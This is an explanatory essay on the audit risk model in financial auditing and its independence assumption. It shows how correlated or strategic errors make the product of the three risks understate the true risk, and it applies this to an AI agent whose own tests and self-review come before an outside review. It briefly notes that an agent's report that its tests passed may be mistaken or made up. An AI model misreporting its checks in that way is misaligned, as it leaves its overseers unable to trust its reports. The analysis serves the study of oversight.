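# Correlated Errors and the Independence Assumption in the Audit Risk Model

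## The audit risk formula and its use on an AI agent's work

The audit risk model is a formula that financial auditors use to decide how much checking a set of accounts needs. It multiplies three probabilities: that a serious error gets into the accounts, that the company's controls fail to stop it, and that the auditor then fails to find it. The product is the chance that the error reaches the people who rely on the accounts. Versions of the formula have been in American auditing standards since the early 1980s. For almost as long, accounting researchers have objected that the three failures may not be independent, in which case the product can understate the risk.

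The same arithmetic seems to fit the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. An agent typically writes a program or an analysis, tests it, reports that the tests passed and hands the result to someone else for review, so there is again a chance of error followed by two checks. But the agent that makes the error also runs the first check, so the objection about independence is stronger here than for a company's accounts.

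### Material error and the three risks

Auditors try to find only material errors, not every error. American auditors long worked from the definition in the PCAOB's *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, a standard since superseded. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States.) An error is material if, in the circumstances, it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. Materiality depends on context as well as size. An amount that is material for one company may be trivial for a larger one, and a small illegal payment can be material if it could well lead to a large liability. The standards use the term "misstatements", which covers fraud as well as honest mistakes. Below, "material error" means any error large enough to change what a user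 of the work would decide.

Inherent risk (IR) is the probability that the work contains a material error before any check. It varies a good deal within one set of accounts. According to the PCAOB text, complex calculations are more likely to be wrong than simple ones, cash is more likely to be stolen than coal, and estimates are riskier than routine facts.

Control risk (CR) is the probability that the producer's own checks miss a material error when one exists. In a company, these are its internal controls, such as a second signature on payments. Some control risk always remains because no system of controls is perfect.

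Detection risk (DR) is the probability that the outside reviewer misses a material error that the earlier checks also missed. An auditor can miss an error by examining only part of the records or by examining the right record and misreading it.

Audit risk (AR) is the probability that a material error arises and remains after every check. It does not include the risk that an auditor wrongly suspects sound accounts. The standard excludes this risk because a false alarm ordinarily leads to more work, which clears it up.

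Inherent risk and control risk exist whether or not anyone conducts an audit, so the auditor can assess them but not change them. Detection risk depends on the auditor's procedures, which makes it the only one of the three that the auditor can change. Using the formula to plan an audit depends on this difference.

### An error's path through the checks

The formula is:

AR = IR × CR × DR

This three-factor form appears in a footnote to *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The formula is easiest to follow as a tree. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, drew it as a ladder on which an error climbs one rung each time a check fails to stop it.

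The figures below serve as a running example throughout. They are illustrative, not measurements of any real agent or auditor. Inherent risk is 0.30, control risk 0.20 and detection risk 0.25. Applied to 1,000 pieces of work, they give this tree:

```
1,000 pieces of work
├── 700 contain no material error
└── 300 contain a material error                  IR = 0.30
    ├── 240: the producer's own checks catch it
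    └── 60: the producer's own checks miss it     CR = 0.20
        ├── 45: the outside reviewer catches it
        └── 15: the outside reviewer misses it    DR = 0.25
```

Fifteen in 1,000 is 0.015, the same as 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25. The 0.30 is a share of all 1,000 pieces, the 0.20 is a share of the 300 flawed pieces, and the 0.25 is a share of the 60 that got past the first check.

The audit risk of 0.015 is the share of everything the producer made that is wrong and gets past the checks. If the checks throw out all the flawed work they catch, 715 pieces remain, and 15 of them, or about 2.1 percent, are wrong. Leslie thought this second figure was the one auditors should care about, because an audit opinion concerns accounts that have already passed.

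### Solving the formula backwards

Auditors mostly use the formula in reverse. They choose the audit risk they are willing to accept, assess inherent risk and control risk, and solve for the detection risk they can afford:

DR = AR / (IR × CR)

In the running example, a target of 0.015 gives a permitted detection risk of 0.015 / (0.30 × 0.20) = 0.25, so the reviewer may miss one in four of the errors that reach review. If the producer's checks missed one error in ten instead of one in five, the reviewer could miss half. If the checks missed only one in twenty, the permitted detection risk would be 1.00, and the formula would allow the review to be skipped. If the producer did no checking, the reviewer could miss only one error in twenty.

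A reviewer who assesses inherent risk and control risk as low can accept a higher detection risk, and so can save money by checking a smaller sample of records or using a cheaper procedure.

The AICPA guide works through such a case. An auditor planning to test a company's accounts receivable, the money its customers owe it, accepts an overall risk of 5 percent. The auditor judges that the controls would miss a material error 30 percent of the time, and that analytical procedures, which compare the figures with earlier years or with budgets, would miss it 80 percent of the time. The detailed test can then have a risk of about 21 percent of missing the error. If an extra analytical procedure reduced the 80 percent to 60, the detailed test's risk could rise to about 27 percent, which would permit a smaller sample. The auditor has to decide whether the smaller sample justifies the extra procedure.

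The 30 and 80 percent in this example are the auditor's judgments, not measurements. The guide offers only broad bands for choosing them: 10 to 30 percent for controls that deserve substantial reliance, 20 to 70 percent for moderate reliance, and 60 to 100 percent for little or none. The bands are wide and overlap, so two auditors with the same opinion of a control could put it at 25 percent and 60 percent.

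According to the PCAOB text, an auditor should not skip direct testing where material errors could exist solely because inherent and control risk were assessed as low. The formula does not prevent this, as the case where the permitted detection risk reached 1.00 shows.

### From SAS 39 to the current standards

The formula entered the modern standards through an appendix on sample sizes in the AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1981), known as SAS 39. It multiplied three risks: that internal controls miss an error, that analytical procedures miss it, and that detailed testing misses it. It left out inherent risk because, according to a footnote that Leslie quotes, this was "difficult and potentially costly to quantify". The model therefore set inherent risk "conservatively at one", as though every account contained a material error before anyone checked it.

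Two years later the AICPA's *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (1983), known as SAS 47, made inherent risk a separate component. Auditors could still set it at the maximum if assessing it would take more effort than it saved. Those who assessed it could test less. In one of Leslie's examples, an inherent risk of 0.75 raised the permitted risk of the detailed test from 0.25 to 0.33 and shrank the sample by about a fifth. With an inherent risk of 0.25 and the same target of 0.03, the auditor needed no detailed test. Leslie considered reductions of this size unjustified. Some members of the AICPA's own task force had worried that auditors under competitive pressure would rely on inherent risk to save work.

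The PCAOB's current standard on audit risk, *AS 1101* (2010), gives no formula. It describes audit risk as "a function of" the risk of material misstatement and detection risk. The risk of material misstatement consists of inherent risk and control risk, and the higher it is, the lower detection risk needs to be. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, uses nearly the same words. But the TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, an American accounting society's summary of the AICPA's newer rules, still describes the risk of material misstatement as the product of inherent and control risk.

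The formula itself also survives, in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the current standard on audit sampling. Its appendix has four factors, because it splits detection risk in two:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AP is the risk that analytical procedures and other relevant tests miss the error, and TD is the risk that the detailed test misses it. The appendix also gives the formula solved for TD, with a table of results for a target audit risk of 5 percent and maximum inherent risk. If neither the controls nor the analytical procedures provide assurance, TD can be at most 5 percent. If the controls miss half of the errors and the analytical procedures miss 30 percent, TD can be as high as 33 percent. For the most favorable combinations, the table has an asterisk instead of a number, which means the detailed test may not be necessary. An amendment that takes effect on December 15, 2026 changes a different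 paragraph but not the appendix.

The PCAOB cautions that the model is not meant as a mathematical formula that includes every factor, though some auditors find it useful for planning. This is a fair description of how auditors use it, and it means that critics who attack the formula as a precise calculation are attacking a claim the standard-setters do not quite make. But the table of permitted risks is calculated by exact division, so an auditor who plans from it relies on the assumptions behind the formula's multiplication.

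### The agent as producer and first checker

Auditors already use the three risks outside financial statement audits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of very large online platforms and search engines, requires auditors to analyze inherent, control and detection risk for each legal obligation they examine. It defines inherent risk as the risk of noncompliance that comes from the nature of the service and the way people use it. Under the regulation, an algorithm can be the subject of the audit or one of the controls on that subject.

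The audit risk formula also fits an AI agent's work. Suppose a company asks an agent for a spreadsheet that forecasts next year's cash. The agent builds it, writes some tests, reads the result over, reports that everything passed and sends it to a reviewer. The spreadsheet may still count one region's sales twice, an error large enough to change whether the company borrows.

| Part of the model | In a financial audit | In an agent's work | Running example |
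|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | The accounts contain a material error before the company's controls act | The agent's draft contains a material error before its own tests and self-review | 0.30 |
| Control risk | The company's controls miss the error | The agent's tests and self-review pass the error | 0.20 |
| Detection risk | The auditor misses it too | The outside reviewer misses it too | 0.25 |
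| Audit risk | The accounts go out with the error and a clean opinion | The user receives the work with the error in it | 0.015 |

Control risk here covers the tests and the self-review together. This follows auditing practice, in which the PCAOB has auditors treat two or more controls as a single procedure when only their combination affects the risk.

The agent's message that its tests passed is a claim about the first check, so it doesn't count as another check. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor and agent share, and who could have tampered with the evidence. An agent's own account of its work gets the lowest grade for evidence, because nothing prevents the agent from getting it wrong or making it up. Logs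 that the agent's provider controls rank one step higher. Self-review gets the lowest grade for control of the auditor. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so good logs cannot compensate for self-review. A reviewer who reads only the "tests passed" message therefore learns very little about the spreadsheet.

The mapping is an analogy, and it is weakest for control risk. In a company, different people normally make an entry and run the control on it. For example, one clerk records the invoice and another approves the payment. Accountants call this segregation of duties, and some controls depend almost entirely on it. An agent that tests its own spreadsheet has no such separation. If it assumes that the two sales columns cover different regions, it may well write a test with the same assumption.

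A smaller difference, which helps the reviewer, is that auditors have to accept a client's inherent and control risk, whereas whoever commissions an agent can often change these risks by switching to another model or supplying the tests. They can also give the agent hundreds of tasks with known answers and count its errors, so estimates of the two risks need not rest on judgment alone.

### Independence in everyday terms

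Two failures are independent when knowing that one has happened gives no information about the other. Suppose two proofreaders each overlook one typo in ten. If their lapses are independent, the second catches nine in ten of the typos the first missed, and together they miss one in a hundred. Now suppose both believe that "accomodate" is the correct spelling. Whenever the first passes that word, so does the second, and if their other lapses remain independent, the pair misses more than one typo in a hundred. Testing each proofreader alone would not reveal the problem, because each may still miss one typo in ten overall.

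The two proofreaders' combined record depends on a conditional risk, which is a risk measured only on the cases where the earlier failures have happened. Here, it is the share of the first proofreader's missed typos that the second also misses. This share equals the second proofreader's ordinary miss rate if their errors are independent, and it can be much higher if they are not.

The wording of the standards allows both kinds of number. The appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines the risks of the later tests conditionally, "given that" the error has occurred and the earlier checks have not caught it. Two paragraphs later, it refers to "these independent risks". *AS 1101* is less specific and defines detection risk as the risk of missing an error that exists, without mentioning whether the controls missed it first, so an auditor could follow that definition and still put the wrong number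 into the formula.

In the running example, whether the tree is correct depends on which set of work the 0.25 came from. It is correct if the reviewer misses a quarter of the 60 flawed pieces that got past the agent's own checks. But someone estimating the figure in advance would more likely test the reviewer on typical flawed drafts, like the full 300. Most of those contain errors that the agent's tests would have caught, and a reviewer may find them easy to catch too.

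## When multiplying the three risks gives the wrong answer

The product of the three risks is exact if the reviewer's miss rate is measured on the flawed pieces that got past the agent's own checks, even if the agent and the reviewer have all the same weaknesses. If the miss rate is measured on other work, the product can be several times too low, and occasionally too high.

### The chain rule

The chain rule of probability gives the chance that several events all happen. For an error that arises and survives both checks, it is:

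P(error, check misses, reviewer misses) = P(error) × P(check misses, given error) × P(reviewer misses, given error and missed check)

The rule is a matter of counting. Multiply the three shares in the running example's tree, and the 300 and the 60 cancel:

300/1,000 × 60/300 × 15/60 = 15/1,000

They cancel whatever the numbers are. If the reviewer missed 50 of the 60 pieces instead of 15, the last fraction would be 50/60 and the product would be 50/1,000, which is again correct. The calculation doesn't assume that the reviewer's failures are independent of the agent's.

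Under the conditional definitions in the PCAOB's appendix, the events in the audit risk model need not be independent, and the formula holds for every client, agent and reviewer. But the same appendix uses the phrase "independent risks", which invites a common reading of audit risk as the joint probability of three independent events. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, took the Australian version of the model to define audit risk implicitly in this way.

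The defense works only for someone who knows the conditional risks, which are harder to measure than ordinary miss rates. In the running example, only 60 errors in 1,000 pieces get past the agent's checks, and finding them takes a better check than the agent's own. It is much easier to use the reviewer's ordinary miss rate and hope that it is close to the conditional one.

The same problem can arise one step earlier, between inherent risk and control risk. *The Audit Risk Model* (Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, Journal of Accountancy, 2000) gives the example of two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. An auditor who looks only at the controls will give both firms the same control risk, but the three researchers think the riskier firm should get a higher one. They admit that they are oversimplifying, and their conclusion needs another premise, because a firm can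 make twice as many errors and still catch the same share of them. Its control risk is higher if the extra errors are of a kind the controls handle badly, or if there are too many for the staff to deal with.

Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, doubted that anyone could assess inherent risk and control risk separately. He compared the auditor to a security worker at the Kansas City airport. The worker might estimate the chance that a departing plane has a gun on board, but has never seen the airport without its controls and so cannot know how many passengers would carry a gun without them. Multiplying separate estimates of the two risks would also be doubtful, because passengers behave differently when they expect a search. Kinney preferred to assess the two risks together, as the chance that an error arises and gets past the controls.

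In the running example this joint risk is 0.06, which can replace the first two factors in the chain rule. The reviewer's risk must still be conditional, so joint assessment solves only half of the problem. Joint assessment is also less necessary for an AI agent than for an airport, because a tester can save the agent's draft before any checks run and count its errors.

Kinney also described a mistake that makes the product too low even when nothing is correlated. He thought many auditors already allowed for inherent risk when they set the control risk. If they then multiplied by inherent risk, they would count it twice. In the running example, such an auditor would enter 0.06 as the control risk and get 0.30 × 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.0045, less than a third of the correct figure.

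### Two checkers with correlated misses

Suppose a tester measures the agent's checks and the reviewer separately on the same 300 flawed drafts. The reviewer must see all 300, including those the agent would normally have fixed. The agent's checks miss a share c of the errors, and the reviewer misses a share d. The joint miss rate, J, is the share of errors that both miss. If the misses are independent, J is c × d.

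To find J in general, score each draft twice. Let X be 1 if the agent's checks miss the error and 0 if they catch it, and let Y be the same for the reviewer. The average of X is c. Because X is only ever 0 or 1, its square equals itself, so its variance is c − c², or c(1 − c). The variance of Y is d(1 − d) for the same reason. The product XY is 1 only when both miss, so its average is J, and the covariance of X and Y is J − cd. The error correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

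r = (J − cd) / √(c(1 − c)d(1 − d))

Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

J = cd + r × √(c(1 − c)d(1 − d))

Ghanem and Al-Bander start from the same relation when they model an AI auditor and the agent it audits. With c = 0.20 and d = 0.25, the square root is about 0.173, so at r = 0.4 the joint miss rate is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.173, or 0.119. *regcorr* (2026), which describes a statistics package for correlated data, shows how to find the probabilities of the other combinations by subtraction. The table applies these probabilities to the 300 flawed drafts. Its last column uses the highest correlation that these two miss rates allow.

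| | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.87 (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 15 | 36 | 60 |
| Only the agent's checks miss | 45 | 24 | 0 |
| Only the reviewer misses | 60 | 39 | 15 |
| Both catch the error | 180 | 201 | 225 |
| Joint miss rate | 0.05 | 0.119 | 0.20 |
| Conditional detection risk | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Audit risk | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.06 |

In every column the agent's checks miss 60 errors and the reviewer misses 75, so testing each one alone always gives the same two miss rates. But at r = 0.4 the reviewer misses 36 of the 60 errors that get past the agent's checks, which is a detection risk of about 0.60 rather than 0.25. The reviewer still catches as many errors overall, but more of them are errors that the agent's checks would have caught anyway.

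Dividing the joint miss rate by c gives the conditional detection risk directly:

conditional DR = d + r × √(d(1 − d)(1 − c)/c)

The fraction (1 − c)/c grows as c shrinks, so a given correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the first check is good. A correlation small enough to ignore between two mediocre checkers can therefore account for nearly all the joint misses of two excellent ones. At r = 0.2, the joint miss rate in the running example is 0.085, or 1.7 times the product. If the agent's checks missed only 5 percent of errors, it would be 2.5 times the product. For two checkers that each miss one error in a hundred, the joint miss rate would be 0.0021 instead of 0.0001, or 21 times the product.

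*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) attributes the effect to selection. In a chain of AI checks where work passes only if every check accepts it, the errors most likely to fool a check are the ones that reach the next, so later checks face errors that are harder to catch than a fresh sample would be.

In one of Han's calculations, each check accepts 30 percent of errors on average, and the correlation between two checks' verdicts is 0.3. The second check then accepts about 51 percent of the errors that the first accepted. If half of the original work was wrong and the checks were independent, 0.24 percent of the work that passed five of them would be wrong. With the correlation, Han calculates 4.7 percent, about 20 times as much. This idealized calculation assumes that the checks never reject correct work, and that their verdicts on any one error are independent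 given that error's own probability of being accepted.

The formula for J also requires r to be the ordinary correlation coefficient used above. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) compares two definitions of correlation using events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. If the events are independent, their joint probability is 0.064. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 0.101 if r is the ordinary coefficient, but only to about 0.070 if r comes from the Frank model. A published correlation therefore belongs in the formula only if it was calculated from misses scored as 0 and 1.

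### Upper and lower limits

Often nobody knows the correlation. The two miss rates still limit the joint miss rate:

max(0, c + d − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(c, d)

The upper limit holds because two checkers cannot both miss an error more often than the better one misses it. The lower limit is above zero only when the two miss rates total more than 100 percent. If one checker misses 60 percent of errors and the other misses 70 percent, at least 30 percent of errors must get past both. These limits are called the Fréchet inequalities, and Ferson and colleagues point out that nobody can narrow them without information about how the events depend on each other.

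For the running example, the joint miss rate can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.20, and audit risk anywhere from 0 to 0.06. Knowing the direction of the dependence narrows these ranges. Ferson and colleagues give the case of components with similar manufacturing and repair histories, for which an analyst might confidently rule out negative dependence. The joint miss rate then lies between cd and the smaller of c and d, which puts audit risk in the running example between 0.015 and 0.06. An auditor who plans from the product of the three risks, 0.015, is therefore assuming the lowest audit risk in that range.

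At the upper limit, the reviewer misses every error that the agent's checks missed. Audit risk is then 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, the same as with no review. Tested alone, this reviewer would still catch 225 of the 300 errors and look useful.

The correlation at this point is 0.87, not 1, because the reviewer misses 75 errors and the agent's checks miss only 60, so they must disagree on at least 15 drafts. At the other extreme, where they never miss the same error, r is about −0.29. These limits come from putting the highest and lowest possible values of J into the formula for r. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), a paper on investment risk, proves them in an appendix.

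Correlations outside the limits give impossible results. Ferson and colleagues put r = −1 into the formula with their probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22 and get a joint probability of −0.124. In the running example, r = 0.9 would give a joint miss rate of 0.206, implying that more errors get past both checks than get past the first.

A correlation is easy to misread because its maximum is not always 1. In the running example, 0.4 is nearly halfway to the maximum. If the agent's checks missed only 5 percent of errors, the maximum would be just under 0.4, and at that correlation the reviewer would catch none of the errors that the checks missed.

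### Easy and hard tasks

If some tasks are harder than others, two checkers' misses will be correlated even when the checkers have different training, habits and information.

Suppose that 80 percent of an agent's tasks are easy and 20 percent are hard. Within each group, the three failures are independent.

| | Easy tasks (80%) | Hard tasks (20%) | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
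| Control risk | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Detection risk | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Audit risk | 0.00225 | 0.351 | 0.072 |

The averages of the first three rows are the running example's 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25, whose product is 0.015. But the true audit risk is 0.072, nearly five times as high. Out of 1,000 tasks:

```
1,000 tasks
├── 800 easy tasks
│   └── 120 contain a material error
│       └── 12 get past the agent's checks
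│           └── about 2 get past the reviewer
└── 200 hard tasks
    └── 180 contain a material error
        └── 108 get past the agent's checks
            └── about 70 get past the reviewer
```

Hard tasks are a fifth of the work, but they contain 60 percent of the errors, 90 percent of the errors that reach the reviewer, and nearly all of those that reach the user. Multiplying the three risks is correct within each group, but multiplying their averages across both groups gives the wrong answer, because easy tasks get four-fifths of the weight in the averages for the two checks and produce very few of the errors that reach the user.

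The control risk of 0.20 and the detection risk of 0.25 are averages over errors spread evenly across tasks. A tester would get these figures by planting one error in each of the 1,000 tasks and counting how many the agent's checks and the reviewer missed. The agent's own errors are not spread evenly. Its checks miss 120 of the 300 errors it makes, so the true control risk is 0.40. The reviewer then misses 72 of those 120, so the true detection risk is 0.60. The chain rule gives the right answer with these conditional risks: 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.072.

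This also explains how audit risk can exceed 0.06, the upper limit for the running example. That limit is based on a miss rate of 0.20 when the checks are applied to the agent's own errors. Here that rate is 0.40, so the limit is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. Someone who knew only the three averages over all tasks could not set a limit below the smallest of them, 0.20.

Correcting for only one of the links still understates audit risk. A tester who measures the joint miss rate on the planted errors finds that both checkers miss the same 9 percent, a correlation of 0.23. This accounts for the link between the two checks, but not for the link between making an error and missing it, and the resulting audit risk is only 0.30 × 0.09 = 0.027. A tester who instead measures each checker on the agent's 300 real errors gets a control risk of 0.40 and a detection risk of 0.45. Their product with the inherent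 risk is 0.054, which is still a quarter too low because the reviewer's detection risk should be measured only on the 120 errors that reach it.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general form of the argument, which he takes from earlier work on software failures. For a task x, let b(x) be the probability that the builder makes an error and t(x) the probability that a verifier misses it. If the two failures are independent on any given task, the chance that an error escapes is the average of b(x) × t(x). This is not the product of the two averages, but:

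average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance cannot be negative if harder tasks are harder for both. For any two tasks, the harder one has values of b and t at least as high as the other's, so the differences in b and t never have opposite signs and their product is never negative. The average of that product over all pairs of tasks is twice the covariance. The covariance is zero only in special cases, such as when b or t is the same for every task. In the example, it is 0.06 for the agent's drafting and its own checks. Adding this to 0.30 × 0.20 gives 0.12, the share of all tasks with an error that gets past the agent's checks. The same argument applies to the outside reviewer, so the gap grows with each check.

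Ghanem proposes measuring the link by dividing a verifier's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates correlated failure. The ratio for the agent's own checks is 0.40/0.20 = 2. For the reviewer, using the errors that reach it, the ratio is 0.60/0.25 = 2.4. Multiplying the three risks therefore understates audit risk by a factor of 2 × 2.4 = 4.8.

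In Ghanem's account, independence depends on the agent, the reviewer and the mix of tasks. A reviewer's errors may be independent of one agent's errors and correlated with another's. If hard tasks rose from 20 to 30 percent of the work in the example, audit risk would rise from 0.072 to 0.107, even with the same agent and reviewer. Conditional risks measured correctly last year can therefore be wrong for this year's work.

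### Checks aimed at each other's blind spots

The product can also overstate the risk when the reviewer is best at finding the errors that the agent's checks are most likely to miss.

Suppose that half of the 300 errors are mistakes in calculation and half come from using the wrong source data. The agent's tests recalculate the totals, so they miss only 4 percent of the calculation errors, but they miss 36 percent of the data errors. Their overall miss rate is still 0.20. The reviewer knows this and spends most of the time tracing figures back to their sources. As a result, the reviewer misses 10 percent of the data errors and 40 percent of the calculation errors, or 25 percent overall. If the misses are independent within each kind of error, this is what gets through:

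| | Calculation errors | Data errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Get past the agent's tests | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Also get past the reviewer | 2.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 |

Audit risk is about 0.008, roughly half the 0.015 obtained by multiplying the three risks. The reviewer's conditional detection risk is 0.13, and the correlation is −0.14. If the reviewer instead concentrated on the calculations, missing 10 percent of calculation errors and 40 percent of data errors, the overall miss rate would still be 25 percent, but about 22 errors would get through and audit risk would be 0.022. A reviewer's average miss rate is therefore not enough to tell these two cases apart.

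Negative dependence also occurs in machinery. Ferson and colleagues describe two redundant safety systems, one of which always responds first to a particular kind of event. That system wears out with use while the other stays in better condition, so the two may fail together less often than if their failures were independent. For AI agents, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) presents a method for limiting the probability that an agent breaks a policy. If users have further information about two complementary tools, they can add to the method an assumption that the tools' failures are negatively correlated.

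Two checks that use different methods may still both fail on the hardest tasks, and this can outweigh the benefit of their different strengths. In the running example, if the control risk of 0.20 is correct for the agent's own errors, the product can understate audit risk by as much as 0.045 but can overstate it by at most 0.015, because the true figure cannot fall below zero.

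## What accounting researchers found wrong with the independence assumption

Cushing and Loebbecke argued in *Analytical Approaches to Audit Risk* (1983) that independence, one of the model's simplifying assumptions, fails in real audits. SAS 39 was two years old, and the AICPA was about to add inherent risk to the formula. Prinsloo traced the argument over the next two decades in *The development and evaluation of risk-based audit approaches* (2008) and concluded that researchers agree the three risks are not statistically independent. They agree less about how much harm this does. Some of the model's defenders accepted the dependence but thought a competent auditor would allow for it.

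### Three dependencies on the client's controls

All of Cushing and Loebbecke's examples, as Prinsloo reports them, start with the quality of the client's controls.

Inherent risk depends on the controls because good controls and a culture of honesty prevent some errors. The standards leave out this effect because they define inherent risk as though the client had no controls. Cushing and Loebbecke proposed defining inherent risk as conditional on the quality of the controls, which they considered the mathematically correct way to write the model.

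The risk that analytical procedures miss an error also depends on the controls. An auditor might compare this year's sales with last year's and look into any unusual change. This works only if last year's figures were right and nobody has adjusted this year's to look normal. Cushing and Loebbecke thought an auditor could assume both only where control risk is low. So if the controls are poor, the comparison is more likely to miss the errors that the controls missed.

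The same applies to detailed tests, which work better on the reliable records that good controls produce. For example, checking invoices against delivery notes reveals little if the warehouse seldom files the notes.

In each case, poor controls raise two of the risks together, so the product is too low. Cushing and Loebbecke warned that an auditor who ignored this could face a much higher risk than planned. They thought a simplified model was acceptable unless it led its user to misunderstand reality or unknowingly make unreliable predictions.

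Graham (1985) described the model as a sequence of events in which an error occurs, the controls fail to correct it, and the auditor fails to find it. He thought that auditors often could not evaluate control risk separately from inherent risk in practice, but that the two were distinct concepts.

SAS 47 seemed to avoid the problem by defining inherent risk on the assumption that there were no related controls. Buckless (1989), in *Modeling External Auditors' Evaluations of Audit Risk*, therefore called the components "independent by definition". Libby, Artman and Willingham had made the same point in 1985, but added that the definition did not remove all the problems of assessment. Conditional definitions make the multiplication valid, as the chain rule shows, but the auditor still has to estimate values that fit those definitions. Buckless combined inherent and control risk into one factor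 in his experiments, partly because the two are hard to assess separately.

### The same controls at two firms

Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler described two firms with identical controls in the Journal of Accountancy. Illustrative numbers show when unequal inherent risk causes a problem for these firms.

Suppose that the controls miss 10 percent of routine errors, such as a mistyped amount, and 60 percent of errors in estimates, such as the share of debts that customers will never pay. The riskier firm makes more errors of both kinds, but most of its extra errors are in estimates. Among 1,000 sets of accounts from firms of each type:

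| | Safer firm | Riskier firm |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a material error | 100 | 300 |
| Routine errors | 80 | 120 |
| Errors in estimates | 20 | 180 |
| Errors that get past the controls | 20 | 120 |
| Control risk | 0.20 | 0.40 |

An auditor who looks only at the controls will give both firms a control risk of 0.20. At the riskier firm, this auditor expects 60 errors in 1,000 to get past the controls, but the true number is 120. With a target audit risk of 0.015, the formula allows a detection risk of 0.25, so the actual audit risk is 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, twice the target.

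If both firms had the same mix of errors, the controls at each would miss 20 percent of them. The riskier firm would still let through three times as many errors, but only because its inherent risk is higher.

The three researchers propose assessing each risk in light of the others, so that the auditor asks how well these controls would handle this firm's errors. They think this takes "subtle, highly skilled judgment". It also takes information that a list of controls does not contain. In the example, the auditor would need to know that 60 percent of the riskier firm's errors are in estimates, and that the controls handle estimates badly.

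### Why the risks rise together or move apart

One cause often raises two risks. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler give the example of aggressive management, which can increase both inherent and control risk. A manager who wants to report higher profits may choose optimistic estimates and discourage staff from questioning them. Prinsloo reports that Morton and Felix argued in 1991 that management's integrity affects detection risk as well as inherent and control risk, and that ignoring this may lead auditors to underestimate audit risk.

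The same cause can distort the auditor's evidence about the controls. Leslie had suggested looking for proof that controls had caught errors. Kinney replied that employees in a poorly controlled company may record errors that the controls never caught, or that were not errors. A company with weak controls could then have an impressive record of caught errors, and the auditor would set control risk too low.

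When a company builds its controls in response to known risks, control risk is instead lower where inherent risk is higher. Leslie, who disagreed with Cushing and Loebbecke about how the two risks are related, compared a financial institution that holds billions of dollars in securities with a maker of concrete expressway supports that each weigh at least two tons. Thieves would soon take the securities from an open office, so the institution needs vaults, armed guards and separate staff for custody and record-keeping. A fence and guard dogs would be a waste of money for the concrete firm. Leslie thought that managers generally aim for the same low risk of error everywhere, and so spend more on controls where inherent risk is higher.

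This pattern makes the product of the average risks too high. Suppose half the companies in a group have an inherent risk of 50 percent and strong controls that miss 12 percent of errors, while the other half have an inherent risk of 10 percent and weak controls that miss 60 percent. At both kinds of company, an error arises and gets past the controls in 6 percent of cases. But the average inherent risk is 30 percent and the average control risk is 36 percent, and their product is 10.8 percent, nearly twice the true figure.

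The direction can also differ between parts of the same company's accounts. Auditors assess risk for each assertion, meaning each claim implied by an entry in the accounts, such as that the inventory exists or is valued correctly. In Leslie's example, securities are easy to steal but easy to value, because independent services publish their prices. The concrete supports are unlikely to be stolen, but valuing them means calculating the weight of the steel rods inside, multiplying it by a price in Deutsche marks per kilogram, and adding freight and duty. An auditor who gave each company a single inherent risk for its inventory would be wrong about one of the two assertions.

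Fraud creates a stronger dependence, because the person responsible can choose an error that the controls will miss. Buckless reports Cushing and Loebbecke's example of an employee who is more tempted to steal when controls are weak, because getting caught is less likely. Weak controls therefore raise inherent risk as well as control risk. Kinney gives a similar example of airport passengers who behave differently when they expect a search.

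Managers can exploit weak controls, and they can also override good ones, for example by ordering a clerk to record a sale that never took place. According to Prinsloo, Kinney (1989) listed override, collusion and accidental human failure as limits on how far an auditor can rely on any system of controls. A record of catching honest mistakes is little evidence that controls will stop an override. The manager who overrides them may also supply the documents that the auditor examines.

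A small amount of fraud can account for much of the audit risk. In the running example, suppose that 10 of the 300 material errors are frauds designed to pass both the controls and the audit, and that the other 290 are honest errors with the usual miss rates. About 14.5 of the honest errors get through, along with all 10 frauds, so audit risk is 0.0245 instead of 0.015. Frauds make up one in thirty of the material errors but about two in five of those that reach the user. Someone who measured the miss rates by planting honest errors would still calculate 0.015, and the test would not reveal that this figure was too low.

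Shibano's *Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (1990) separates nonstrategic audit risk, which comes from accidental errors, from strategic audit risk, which comes from intentional ones. He based his model on a theory of testing in which the auditor and the company respond to each other. According to Prinsloo, Shibano concluded that the standard model helps auditors detect errors but not irregularities, because procedures that detect accidental errors do not necessarily detect deliberate deception. This objection is more serious than correlation because an auditor can measure a correlation from last year's cases and correct for it, but a company that learns of the correction can change what it hides and where.

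### Waller's objection to the definitions

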